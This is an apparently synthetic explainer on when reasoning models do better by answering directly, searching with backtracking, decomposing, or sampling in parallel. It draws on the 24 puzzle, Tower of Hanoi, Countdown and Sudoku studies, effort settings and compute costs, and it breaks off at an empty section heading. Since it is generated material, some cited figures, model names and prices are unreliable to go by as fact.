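# Explicit search and problem decomposition in reasoning models: when they help and when they waste effort

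## How a language model searches for an answer

Reasoning models are large language models that write out their working before they answer. On a hard problem, the working can amount to a search, in which the model tries an approach, finds that it doesn't work, and goes back to try another, or splits the problem into parts and solves those. The same model can often answer immediately instead. Searching takes more computing time and produces a longer text for anyone checking where the answer came from. Whether it leads to a better answer depends on the problem, the form of the search, and whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

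### Tokens and reasoning traces

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, the token is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Nothing in this loop deletes a token, so a model that starts an answer badly has to continue from the bad start unless it has room to write that the start was bad and begin again.

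A model works through a problem in its *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before its final answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives the trace's length as anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI bills these tokens as output but does not show them, though users can see a summary. Users can also set a *token budget*, the most text a model may write on a problem.

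DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, does show its traces, and Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe their usual structure in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. They read traces by hand, drew up a list of stages, and had another model, GPT-4o, label 400 traces from four kinds of task. A trace opens by restating the problem. The next stage, usually the longest, divides the problem into parts and reaches a provisional answer. In the shorter stages that follow, which often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively", the model rechecks that answer or tries another route. The trace ends with a statement of confidence. Restatements were about the same length on every kind of task, but the amount of reconsidering varied widely. In one example, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white, and the problem is to find the total number of bolts. The trace reaches 3 within a few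 lines, then returns three more times to what "half that much" could refer to, and gets 3 every time.

### The search tree for one puzzle

In one arithmetic puzzle, the goal is to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

A *search tree* is a diagram of the states reached from a starting problem, with one branch for each choice tried. In this puzzle, a state is the set of numbers still in play, and a choice replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient. The root is the starting state, 4, 9, 10 and 13. Four numbers make 6 pairs, and 4 operations on each pair give 24 first moves, counting one difference and one quotient per pair. Choosing 10 − 4 leads to the state 6, 9 and 13, while choosing 4 + 9 leads to 10, 13 and 13. Each of these three-number states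 has 3 pairs and therefore 12 branches. The two numbers left after the second move can combine in 4 ways, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths from the root to a final number. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gives the same count for four-number games of this type.

Only five of the 1,152 paths end at 24 if one always subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so a program that picked its moves at random would succeed about once in 230 tries. These five paths give two different solutions, the one above and 4 × (9 + 10 − 13), because the tree counts the same calculation again when its steps come in a different order. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, notes that in written reasoning generally, two different sequences of steps can arrive at the same situation, and a search will explore that situation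 twice unless it detects the repeat.

Most failing paths go wrong at the first move. Only four of the 24 possible first moves (10 − 4, 13 − 9, 9 + 10 and 13 − 10) can still lead to a solution. Each of the other twenty leads to a *dead end*, a state from which no solution can be reached. A solver may not recognize a dead end. For example, 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which don't look hopeless, and there are 48 paths to try from there. *Backtracking* means returning to an earlier state to try a different choice. *Pruning* means dropping a branch without exploring it further. Pruning right after the first move avoids 48 useless paths if the branch is a dead end, but loses a route to the answer if it isn't.

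### Five ways to handle the puzzle

In *direct answering*, the model writes little or no reasoning before its answer. For this puzzle, it immediately writes an expression such as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), which takes about a dozen tokens. The first few tokens already fix the first pair of numbers. Any comparison of alternatives has to happen inside the network's computation, where a reader cannot see it, and a wrong expression doesn't show what the model considered.

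In *self-search*, the model explores within its own reasoning trace. Suppose it has to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. It might begin with 13 + 9 = 22, try 22 + 10 = 32 and 32 − 4 = 28, then go back to 22 and try 22 − 10 = 12 and 12 × 4 = 48. It then abandons 22, returns to the original four numbers and writes 10 − 4 = 6, 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24. This is *sequential search*, in which the model makes its attempts one after another in a single trace and can use the earlier ones when choosing what to try next. Five of the eight calculations are in abandoned branches, so the trace's *failed-step fraction*, the share of steps in such branches, is 5/8.

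*Underthinking* is leaving a promising line of reasoning before working it out. The model would have done this here if it had written 10 − 4 = 6 and then switched to a different first step before trying anything with 9 and 13. *Overthinking* is continuing to reason after further reasoning has stopped improving the answer, as in the robe problem.

*Parallel sampling* makes several independent attempts at the same problem and then picks one answer. For example, the model might receive the same prompt eight times. Because sampling is partly random, one attempt may open with 4 + 9 and another with 10 − 4. The attempts share no information, so three of them may reach the same dead end, but a bad opening in one doesn't affect the rest.

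With *outside tree search*, a separate program stores the tree and decides which branch the model extends next. The program prompts the model for some first moves, then for an estimate of how likely each resulting set of numbers is to make 24, and then has the model continue from the sets it rated more likely. Sharon describes this as a division of labor in which the program controls the whole search, while the model supplies suggestions and estimates for one state at a time.

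*Decomposition* splits a problem into sub-problems and combines their answers. Since 24 is 6 × 4, the model can look for one pair of numbers that makes 6 and another that makes 4. A first move can produce 24 results, of which exactly one is 6 (10 − 4) and exactly one is 4 (13 − 9). These use different numbers, so the model can solve the puzzle after at most 24 small calculations. How much work decomposition avoids depends on choosing the right split. A model that started from 24 = 8 × 3 would face a sub-problem with no solution, because no pair makes 8, even though the puzzle has two solutions.

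The methods also combine. Each of eight parallel attempts can be a long self-search, and a self-search usually contains some decomposition.

### Picking one answer out of many

Parallel sampling produces several answers, and there are different ways to choose one. A *majority vote* picks the answer that occurs most often. *Best-of-n* picks the answer, out of n attempts, that a judge scores highest. The judge can be a second model trained to give scores or a *checker*, a procedure that tests whether a proposed answer or step is correct. A checker for the puzzle is easy to write because it only has to evaluate the expression and confirm that it equals 24 and uses each number once.

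*Coverage*, also written pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. It measures what the attempts contain, whether or not anybody can pick it out. For a single problem it follows from the chance p that one attempt succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance of at least one success is

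1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 0.3 and n = 8, coverage is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%. A majority vote over the same eight attempts will usually miss the correct answer if the wrong attempts agree with each other, because on average only 2.4 of the eight are right, and more than half are right just 6% of the time. If the wrong attempts all differ, two or three matching correct ones can be enough to win. Voting therefore does worst on problems where one wrong answer is especially likely. With a perfect checker, best-of-n succeeds whenever any attempt does, so its score equals coverage whether or not the wrong attempts agree.

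The formula can be inaccurate when p is an average over many problems. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles of this kind, with 4, 9, 10 and 13 as their worked example. When GPT-4 wrote out three equations in a row and then answered, a single attempt succeeded 4% of the time. With p = 0.04 and n = 100, the formula predicts coverage of 98%, but measured coverage was 49%. This is probably because p varied a great deal between puzzles, with GPT-4 solving some fairly often but having a chance close to zero on many others, where a hundred attempts are little better than one.

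A majority vote over 100 attempts solved only 9% of the puzzles. So in about four puzzles out of ten, at least one attempt was correct but the vote didn't select it. Voting also suits this task badly, whatever the model, because the answer is an expression. Correct expressions can take several forms, so their votes may split. Yao and colleagues note that voting fits tasks with a limited range of possible answers, such as multiple choice.

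### A short history

The idea of problem solving as movement through a tree is much older than language models. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed it in the 1950s, in some of the first work on artificial intelligence.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write intermediate steps, for instance by showing it a few worked examples first. It improved results in arithmetic and logic. But a chain of thought in this early form follows a single path down the tree from the root, and the model can't go back after a wrong step. This weakness showed on the number puzzle, where GPT-4 did slightly worse with a chain of thought (4%) than when it answered directly (7.3%). Yao and colleagues found that around 60% of the chains had already failed by the end of their first equation.

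Tree of Thoughts, a tree search run by a program outside the model, appeared in May 2023 and raised GPT-4's success rate on the puzzles to 74%. GPT-4 was the same model as in the earlier result, but the program now had it rate several possible equations at each step and carried the five most promising forward.

The next step was to have the model do the search itself. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that training had taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one failed. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while the earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. Taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. Using a learned scorer to choose the best of 1,000 attempts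 raised it to 93%, though some of that last gain may come from the larger number of attempts rather than the scorer.

A version of o1 with extra training in programming attempted the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 solutions per problem. It generated many more candidates than that, and choosing 50 with the help of tests and a learned scorer earned 213 points. OpenAI estimated that choosing at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The model was already writing solutions worth far more than 213 points, but the selection method failed to pick them.

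OpenAI did not publish its training recipe or o1's raw traces, but DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and is adjusted toward whatever earns a reward. The problems came from mathematics, programming and logic, where simple rules can check the result. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and an attempt earned reward only for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning in the required format. Training then made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. It did not reward backtracking directly, but attempts in which the model rechecked its work and tried alternatives presumably ended in correct answers more often, so the habit grew. As training went on, the traces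 lengthened, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent at one stage, and the share of AIME problems solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Training built these habits on what the underlying model had already learned. Guo and colleagues say that it had taken in a large amount of written reasoning from the web, including answers that OpenAI's models had generated. Unlike R1-Zero, whose traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the released DeepSeek-R1 was trained partly on example traces that people had filtered and corrected. Marjanović and colleagues warn that this editing may partly explain any resemblance to human reasoning.

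Current models let users set how much they reason. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels for Claude Fable 5.2, from low to max, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same five for the model of that name. Google Cloud documents a similar setting for Gemini 3 and later models.

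## When to answer directly and when to search

Search is worthwhile when a problem allows many wrong moves and the model can recognize one after making it. If the model couldn't tell a failed branch from a successful one, backtracking would only replace one guess with another. In the puzzle of making 24 from four numbers, most first moves lead to dead ends, and a failed branch is easy to identify because it ends on a different number. Each move also determines which numbers remain for the next.

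Direct answering suits plain recall and short routine steps. If a model hasn't learned the capital of Mongolia, writing out alternatives won't supply it. Converting three hours to minutes leaves little room for error. On requests like these, a long trace uses more compute and sometimes leads the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Some tasks have steps that depend on one another but no choices to make. To add a long column of numbers, for example, a model needs each running total to compute the next, so it has to write out its work but not backtrack. A long reasoning trace may therefore contain a lot of search or almost none.

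### Long tasks without choices

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task of this kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words, then a list of words whose numbers the models had to sum. The models only had to look up each number and add it, which required no outside knowledge or planning.

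Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words whose values each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. When they had to answer at once, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed more than 100. Among other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These are 2025 models, so the exact lengths are out of date, but the gap between answering at once and writing out the steps is very large.

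The same study tested whether parallel sampling could replace the written steps. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, received two words at a time and updated its total after each pair. In one condition it wrote out its reasoning. In the other it gave enough direct answers to use about as many tokens, and a majority vote picked the total. Voting did slightly better than a single direct answer but much worse than written reasoning. Sinha and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from only one model. The result makes sense, though, because voting can remove scattered errors but can't supply the intermediate work that every direct answer leaves out.

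Small differences in accuracy per step matter a great deal on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing about 693. Real models without written reasoning did worse than this because their accuracy fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but after 15 turns of one word each, its chance of having made no errors was below 50%. The models' own earlier mistakes caused part of this decline. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, later answers got worse. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show this effect.

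### Puzzles of increasing size

Puzzles add the choices that the word task lacks, and an experimenter can make them larger without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four of them at Apple:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk moves at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
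- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to trade places by sliding or jumping forward. With n of each color this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

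The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between DeepSeek-R1 (with thinking) and DeepSeek-V3 (without). Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the thinking models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds fell to nearly zero accuracy, though the thinking models did so at a slightly larger size.

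Shojaee and colleagues also counted thinking tokens. The counts rose as puzzles grew, then fell near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly far below their token limit. The fall was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude. A short trace therefore doesn't reliably indicate an easy problem, because a model may also write little on a problem that is far too hard for it.

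Alex Lawsen soon replied to the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objecting that Tower of Hanoi solutions become too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks fits in 64,000 tokens, but the solution for 13 does not. Lawsen quoted a model that broke off its list of moves "to avoid making this too long". When asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen said Claude Opus did most of the writing, and the technology news site The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and that it contains many mistakes.

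Its argument about length explains only part of the result. Most models had collapsed before nine disks, even though the full list of moves for nine disks needs only about 5,000 tokens. The Apple team adds, in an appendix to the longer version of *The Illusion of Thinking*, that the first illegal move with eight disks came at around move 40 of 255. The program test also has a weakness, since the standard Hanoi program appears in many textbooks and a model can write it from memory.

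Lawsen's other objection was correct. A boat with three seats can't get six or more pairs across the river, so some of the River Crossing problems had no solution, and the models scored zero for not finding one. The Apple team has since limited that puzzle to fewer than six pairs. It points out that models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and that the three-pair puzzle takes just 11 moves to solve.

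In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they avoided long outputs by asking for only a few moves at a time, with each request continuing from the last position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable cases. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat.

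That last result is probably the most useful for deciding when to search. The 100-pair problem needs up to 200 moves but has plenty of valid routes, whereas with five pairs and three seats, most sequences of crossings soon break a rule. The share of available choices that lead to a dead end is therefore a better guide to how much search a problem needs than the problem's size.

The Apple team also gave models the correct procedure for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors came from carrying out the procedure, not from finding it. But a steady rate of such slips would not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, or why it could go wrong after only four moves on River Crossing.

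### Results from 2026

Newer models get much further on at least one of these puzzles. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro block-stacking problems that required it to uncover particular blocks in separate towers and stack them in order. It solved problems with more than 100 such blocks, while two conventional planning programs, each with a 60-second limit, stopped solving them at about 25. Gemini used around 47 thinking tokens per move of the shortest plan, even as the problems grew. Failed attempts tended to be among the longest, so the drop in effort that the Apple team saw in 2025 did not appear here.

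However, these problems involve little search. Each tower held at most one of the wanted blocks, so the model could clear the towers one by one without affecting the others. When Bohnet and colleagues put two wanted blocks in each tower, Gemini still produced a valid plan about 58% of the time, but the share of problems it solved in the fewest possible moves fell from 21% to 10%. (The 21% seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that Gemini's successful plans on the easier version were always the shortest possible.) The study is strong evidence that a 2026 model can carry out a long plan, but weaker evidence about whether it can recover from wrong turns.

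In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles that ranged from Sudoku to Rubik's Cube. They report that accuracy was high on small versions but dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, as the puzzles got larger. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. They argue that a model following a real algorithm would lose accuracy gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests shallow pattern matching.

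This argument is weak for Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves doubles with each disk. A model that got every move right with 99% probability would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disk puzzle 28% of the time and the nine-disk puzzle less than 1% of the time. That would look like a collapse even though the model's reasoning had not changed. Stronger models have also replaced the ones used in both 2026 studies, so failure probably now starts at larger problem sizes. For long mechanical work such as Tower of Hanoi, asking for a program and running it is safer than any amount of written reasoning.

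### Skipping the thinking section

Reasoning models usually explore in a marked thinking section and then write a clean solution. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled in the thinking section themselves with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to its solution. The experiment shows what happens when a model writes out one route without exploring others first. This isn't strictly direct answering, because the solution still contains worked steps.

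Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They tested it on mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving. With no limit on length, skipping the thinking section cut token use by a factor of 2 to 5. The model did worse on single attempts at mathematics and programming, but the share of problems it solved at least once caught up as the number of attempts grew. On theorem proving, it did about as well without the thinking section even on a single attempt.

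Ma and colleagues then compared the two modes at equal token budgets. With 700 tokens per attempt on AMC 2023, a set of problems from an American high-school contest, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the model had to answer immediately when it reached its budget, and it can still be exploring at 700 tokens. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking scored higher on single attempts, but skipping it gave higher coverage with two or more.

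A user benefits from higher coverage only if something can pick out the correct answers. The results from Ma and colleagues show how much can get lost at this stage:

| Exam and token budget | Mode | Coverage | Majority vote | Vote weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | Thinking | 73.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | No thinking | 77.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | Thinking | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
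| AIME 2025, 3,500 | No thinking | 53.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | Thinking | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | No thinking | 95.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% |

On AIME 2025, skipping the thinking section raised coverage by almost 14 percentage points, or about four of the exam's 30 problems, but majority voting solved only one more problem. The samples included correct answers to the other newly covered problems, but wrong answers got more votes.

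A checker removes this loss. Ma and colleagues had the model prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They used Lean to pick out the correct proofs, and parallel attempts without thinking then matched the accuracy of a full thinking trace while using a quarter of the tokens and a seventh of the waiting time.

These savings may not carry over to problems that need more backtracking. Shojaee and colleagues also compared coverage at equal numbers of tokens, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two DeepSeek models. On MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, coverage was about the same with and without thinking. On medium-sized puzzles, it was clearly higher with thinking. One likely reason is that many exam problems follow a familiar method, which a model has a fair chance of choosing in any one attempt. In a puzzle with many dead ends, an attempt without backtracking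 rarely succeeds, and many repeated attempts may help only a little.

Turning the thinking off isn't always straightforward either. Zhu and Li (2025) note in their survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, that models trained by reinforcement learning often keep reasoning when told to skip to the answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* when they ended the thinking section partway through. In one method, a program inserted the marker that normally ends the section once the model was confident in a trial answer. In the other, it inserted the marker once several trial answers agreed.

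After an early stop, some models kept reasoning in the final answer section and then wrote a second end marker. Averaged over five benchmarks, this happened in fewer than 3% of cases for Qwen3-14B but in 23% to 34% for QwQ-32B, depending on the stopping method. It was more common when the early stop cut off more reasoning. When a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did this on AIME problems, it typically wrote more than 4,600 further tokens before the second marker, with 22 uses of "Wait". Counting only the tokens in the thinking section therefore overestimates how many the early stop saved.

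Some of this extra reasoning was useful. Koh and colleagues mostly prevented it by increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker, but accuracy then fell from 92% to 80% on the 99 MATH-500 problems where that model had continued reasoning.

### Choosing an effort level

Users of commercial models usually make this choice through the effort setting. The name of a level doesn't tell a user how much accuracy it will add on a particular task. The simplest way to find out is to take a few dozen typical requests with known answers, run them at two levels, and record accuracy and total tokens. The price of the higher level is then

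extra tokens per request / gain in accuracy,

which gives the number of tokens spent for each additional correct answer.

Suppose that on customer questions the higher level uses 4,500 more tokens per request and raises accuracy from 92% to 95%. Each additional correct answer then takes 150,000 extra tokens. If on scheduling problems it uses 9,000 more tokens per request but raises accuracy from 20% to 70%, each additional correct answer takes only 18,000, despite the larger increase per request. The harm a wrong answer would do also matters, since 150,000 tokens may be justified for a medical question and wasteful for a film recommendation.

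### Four requests

A model should answer a question like "When did the Suez Canal open?" directly. The answer, 1869, is a single recalled fact, and no intermediate result would help. If the model can't recall the date, it should look it up, because reasoning can at best produce a plausible guess. Answering who was British prime minister when the canal opened depends on first knowing the year, so it helps to write the year down, but a line or two is enough.

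The question "What do these twelve expenses add up to?" needs written working but no search. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, large models that answered at once failed on more than six numbers, while reasoning models got past 100 by keeping running totals. A low effort level should be enough if the model writes its totals down. For several hundred expenses, a spreadsheet or a short program uses less compute and is more reliable.

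Suppose a model has to schedule talks by Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. Ana has to speak before Ben, Dev has to follow Ben immediately, and Chloe can't go first or last. If the model tries Ana first and Ben second, Dev has to go third and Chloe last, which breaks a rule. The model can detect this immediately, go back and move Ben to third place, which gives Ana, Chloe, Ben, Dev, the only valid order of the 24 possible. Search is much more valuable with ten speakers, because there are more than 3.6 million possible orders. If one long trace fails, a user can run several attempts, check each schedule against the rules and keep any that passes.

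*Can you prove this theorem?* A hard proof has steps that depend on one another and many plausible wrong turns, so it calls for a high effort level. Its dead ends are harder to recognize than those in the schedule, because a model can work for pages toward an intermediate claim that turns out to be false. If the user can state the theorem in Lean, many shorter attempts are also worth trying, since Lean will reject the invalid ones. Somebody has to read a proof written in ordinary prose, so fifty candidates may be less useful than one that a mathematician has time to check.

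## One long search or many separate attempts

A model can use 32,000 tokens on a hard problem in one reasoning trace or in eight separate traces of 4,000 tokens each. Which works better depends on the problem and on the model's training. The two options also require different amounts of computing resources, even though the total number of tokens is the same.

### What 32,000 tokens cost

A model does two kinds of work for each token. One kind processes the token itself and takes the same amount of computation wherever the token stands. The other, called attention, compares the token with every earlier one, so it grows as the trace gets longer. Qin and colleagues estimate the computation for N traces of T tokens each as

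N × L × (a × T + d × T(T + 1)/2),

where L is the number of layers in the network, d is its width (how many values represent each token) and a is the fixed work per token in one layer. The fixed part comes to the same total for one trace of 32,000 tokens as for eight of 4,000. The attention part grows with the square of the length. The long trace needs about 512 million comparisons between tokens in each layer, and the eight short ones need 64 million altogether, which is an eighth.

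How much this matters depends on the size of the model. In a network with a width of 5,000 and fixed computation of 14.5d² per token, a fairly typical ratio, attention adds about 22% to the computation for the long trace and 3% for the short ones, so the long trace takes about 19% more computation. The formula counts only one of attention's two large multiplications, and including both raises the difference to about 37%.

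The difference in waiting time is much larger. A model generates the tokens in each chain one at a time, so *ThreadWeaver* (2025) and *Parallel-Probe* (2026) both measure delay by the number of tokens in the longest chain. At 100 tokens per second, the long trace takes more than five minutes, while eight short ones run in parallel take 40 seconds.

Eight short traces running together can use about as much memory as one long trace of the same total length, because the model stores data for every token it may need to look back at. Running them one at a time needs only an eighth of that memory. Running them together makes better use of the hardware, though, because the processor can advance all eight traces by one token each time it reads the network's weights. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists unused processor memory among the drawbacks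 of purely sequential methods.

Customers usually pay a flat rate per token, so the extra attention computation doesn't raise their bill. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists October prices of $1.20 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at peak hours and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. At these rates, 32,000 tokens cost about 4 cents with Flash and 64 cents with Opus, whether they are in one trace or split across eight. With eight attempts, customers also pay for the prompt eight times and for any model that reads the attempts and picks one.

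### Countdown and Sudoku

Qin and colleagues compared the two forms of search on two puzzles, Countdown and Sudoku. In Countdown, the solver combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target that changes from game to game. In Sudoku, the solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The Sudoku grids were hard, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in at the start.

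They trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. The training examples came from a conventional program that ran a *depth-first search*, which follows one branch to its end and then returns to the most recent choice with untried options. For each game, one model learned from the program's complete traces, including dead ends, and another learned from only the correct path in each trace.

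In the test, the models trained on complete traces wrote one long trace of up to 4,096 tokens, backtracking as they went. The models trained only on solutions made many independent attempts, and a checker accepted any correct one. The test used 200 new puzzles for each game and compared the two methods at equal computation, according to the formula above. Parallel sampling consistently did better on Countdown, and sequential search did on Sudoku.

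Much of the difference seems to come from the depth of the search tree. A Countdown game takes three moves, so an attempt without backtracking has only three chances to go wrong. A hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells, and one wrong digit ruins the attempt. To test this explanation, Qin and colleagues made Countdown deeper by stacking two games, using the target of the first as one of the numbers in the second. Parallel sampling's lead shrank and sometimes disappeared. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells, and sequential search's lead shrank for the 38-million-parameter models. Results for a smaller model size were unclear.

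Poor training examples also limited sequential search on Countdown. The program solved only 57% of the training puzzles because it pruned states by a rough rule that sometimes removed the correct path. The model that imitated it solved 102 of the 200 test puzzles (51%), close to the program's rate, and tended to make the most mistakes on the same puzzles as the program. Larger versions, up to 144 million parameters, did no better. The model trained only on solutions had no search order to copy, and it found most of its correct answers in fewer than ten attempts. On Sudoku, the program solved 97% of the test grids, so imitating it set no such limit, and larger models did better.

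The Countdown traces were also wordier than necessary. Qin and colleagues trained another model on traces that skipped one step of the search, which the model then had to work out internally. This model solved 124 puzzles, compared with 102 for the original, which put it roughly level with parallel sampling. However, it failed on 19 puzzles that the original had solved.

Reinforcement learning changed how the two Countdown models compared. Qin and colleagues trained both further on the same puzzles, rewarding correct answers with the method DeepSeek used for R1. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, well above the rate of the program it had learned from, and followed that program's search order less closely. The solution-only model got much better on its first attempt, solving 82 of the 200 puzzles, or 41%. (The paper also gives this result as 42.5%, which doesn't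 match the count.) But it could already solve those 82 puzzles within 64 attempts before this training, and afterward its attempts were so alike that making more of them hardly helped.

The Countdown result for models trained only by imitation is weak evidence about current reasoning models, which have been trained with reinforcement learning on long traces. The effect of depth is more likely to apply to current models, because it comes from the puzzles themselves.

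### Ten forks in a row

If a path forks ten times, and at each fork one branch leads on and the other is a dead end, an attempt that chooses blindly and never turns back succeeds with probability 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024. It takes about 710 such attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. A search that recognizes each dead end at once needs at most two tries per fork, or 20 in total. Each additional fork doubles the number of blind attempts needed but adds at most two tries to the search.

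The advantage depends on recognizing dead ends early. If every wrong path looked fine until after the tenth fork, a search would have to check the 1,024 complete paths one by one. On average, it would try about half of them before finding the right one, which is only twice as good as guessing.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved in *Let Me Think!* that one long chain of reasoning can accomplish as much as exponentially many short ones on certain network problems. In these problems, a network of points joined by lines has two separate, identical parts, and the task is to say which of two target points lies in the same part as a given starting point.

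They prove that a single chain can solve the problem if its length can grow as a power of the number of points. A majority vote over fixed-length chains does no better than a coin toss on large networks, even if the number of chains grows at such a rate. The vote fails because a language model has a fixed number of layers, so a fixed-length chain carries out a fixed number of steps in sequence, and voting adds only a little more. The proof assumes that such shallow computation can't solve every problem solvable with very little memory.

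The exponential gap comes from a second theorem, about a simplified model of reasoning in which a chain gets information about the network only by querying the neighbors of a point it has already reached. Each query counts as one step. The network is a row of d junctions, with a short route of length l and a long route of length 2l between each junction and the next. The shortest path through the network has length ld, but the chain has no information about which routes are short, so its choices are guesses.

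With slightly more than 2ld steps, a chain almost always gets through when d is large. With fewer than 1.5ld, it needs unusual luck at the junctions. If the limit is (1 − δ) × 1.5ld steps, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, the chance of a correct answer is at most

1/2 + exp(−3δ²d/4).

For δ = 0.2 and 200 junctions, this is less than 50.3%. The advantage over a coin toss shrinks exponentially with d, so a majority vote needs exponentially many chains to make up for it. Cutting the length by somewhat more than a quarter is enough to cause this exponential growth.

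Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that no proof connects real language models to the simplified one, so the link depends on their experiments. They trained small models on similar networks with added dead ends. On the largest network, a model trained on depth-first search traces always found a valid path. One trained on direct paths did so 11% of the time, and one trained on shortest paths never did. This is the opposite of the Countdown result, probably because a model can work out part of a three-move game without writing it down, but can't determine where an unexplored route ends.

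They also tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models from the first half of 2025. Majority voting helped these models only when each attempt could run to about a thousand tokens, partly because the models spent many tokens describing their plan. Once the attempts were long enough, adding more of them was a better use of tokens than making them longer.

### Why later attempts repeat earlier ones

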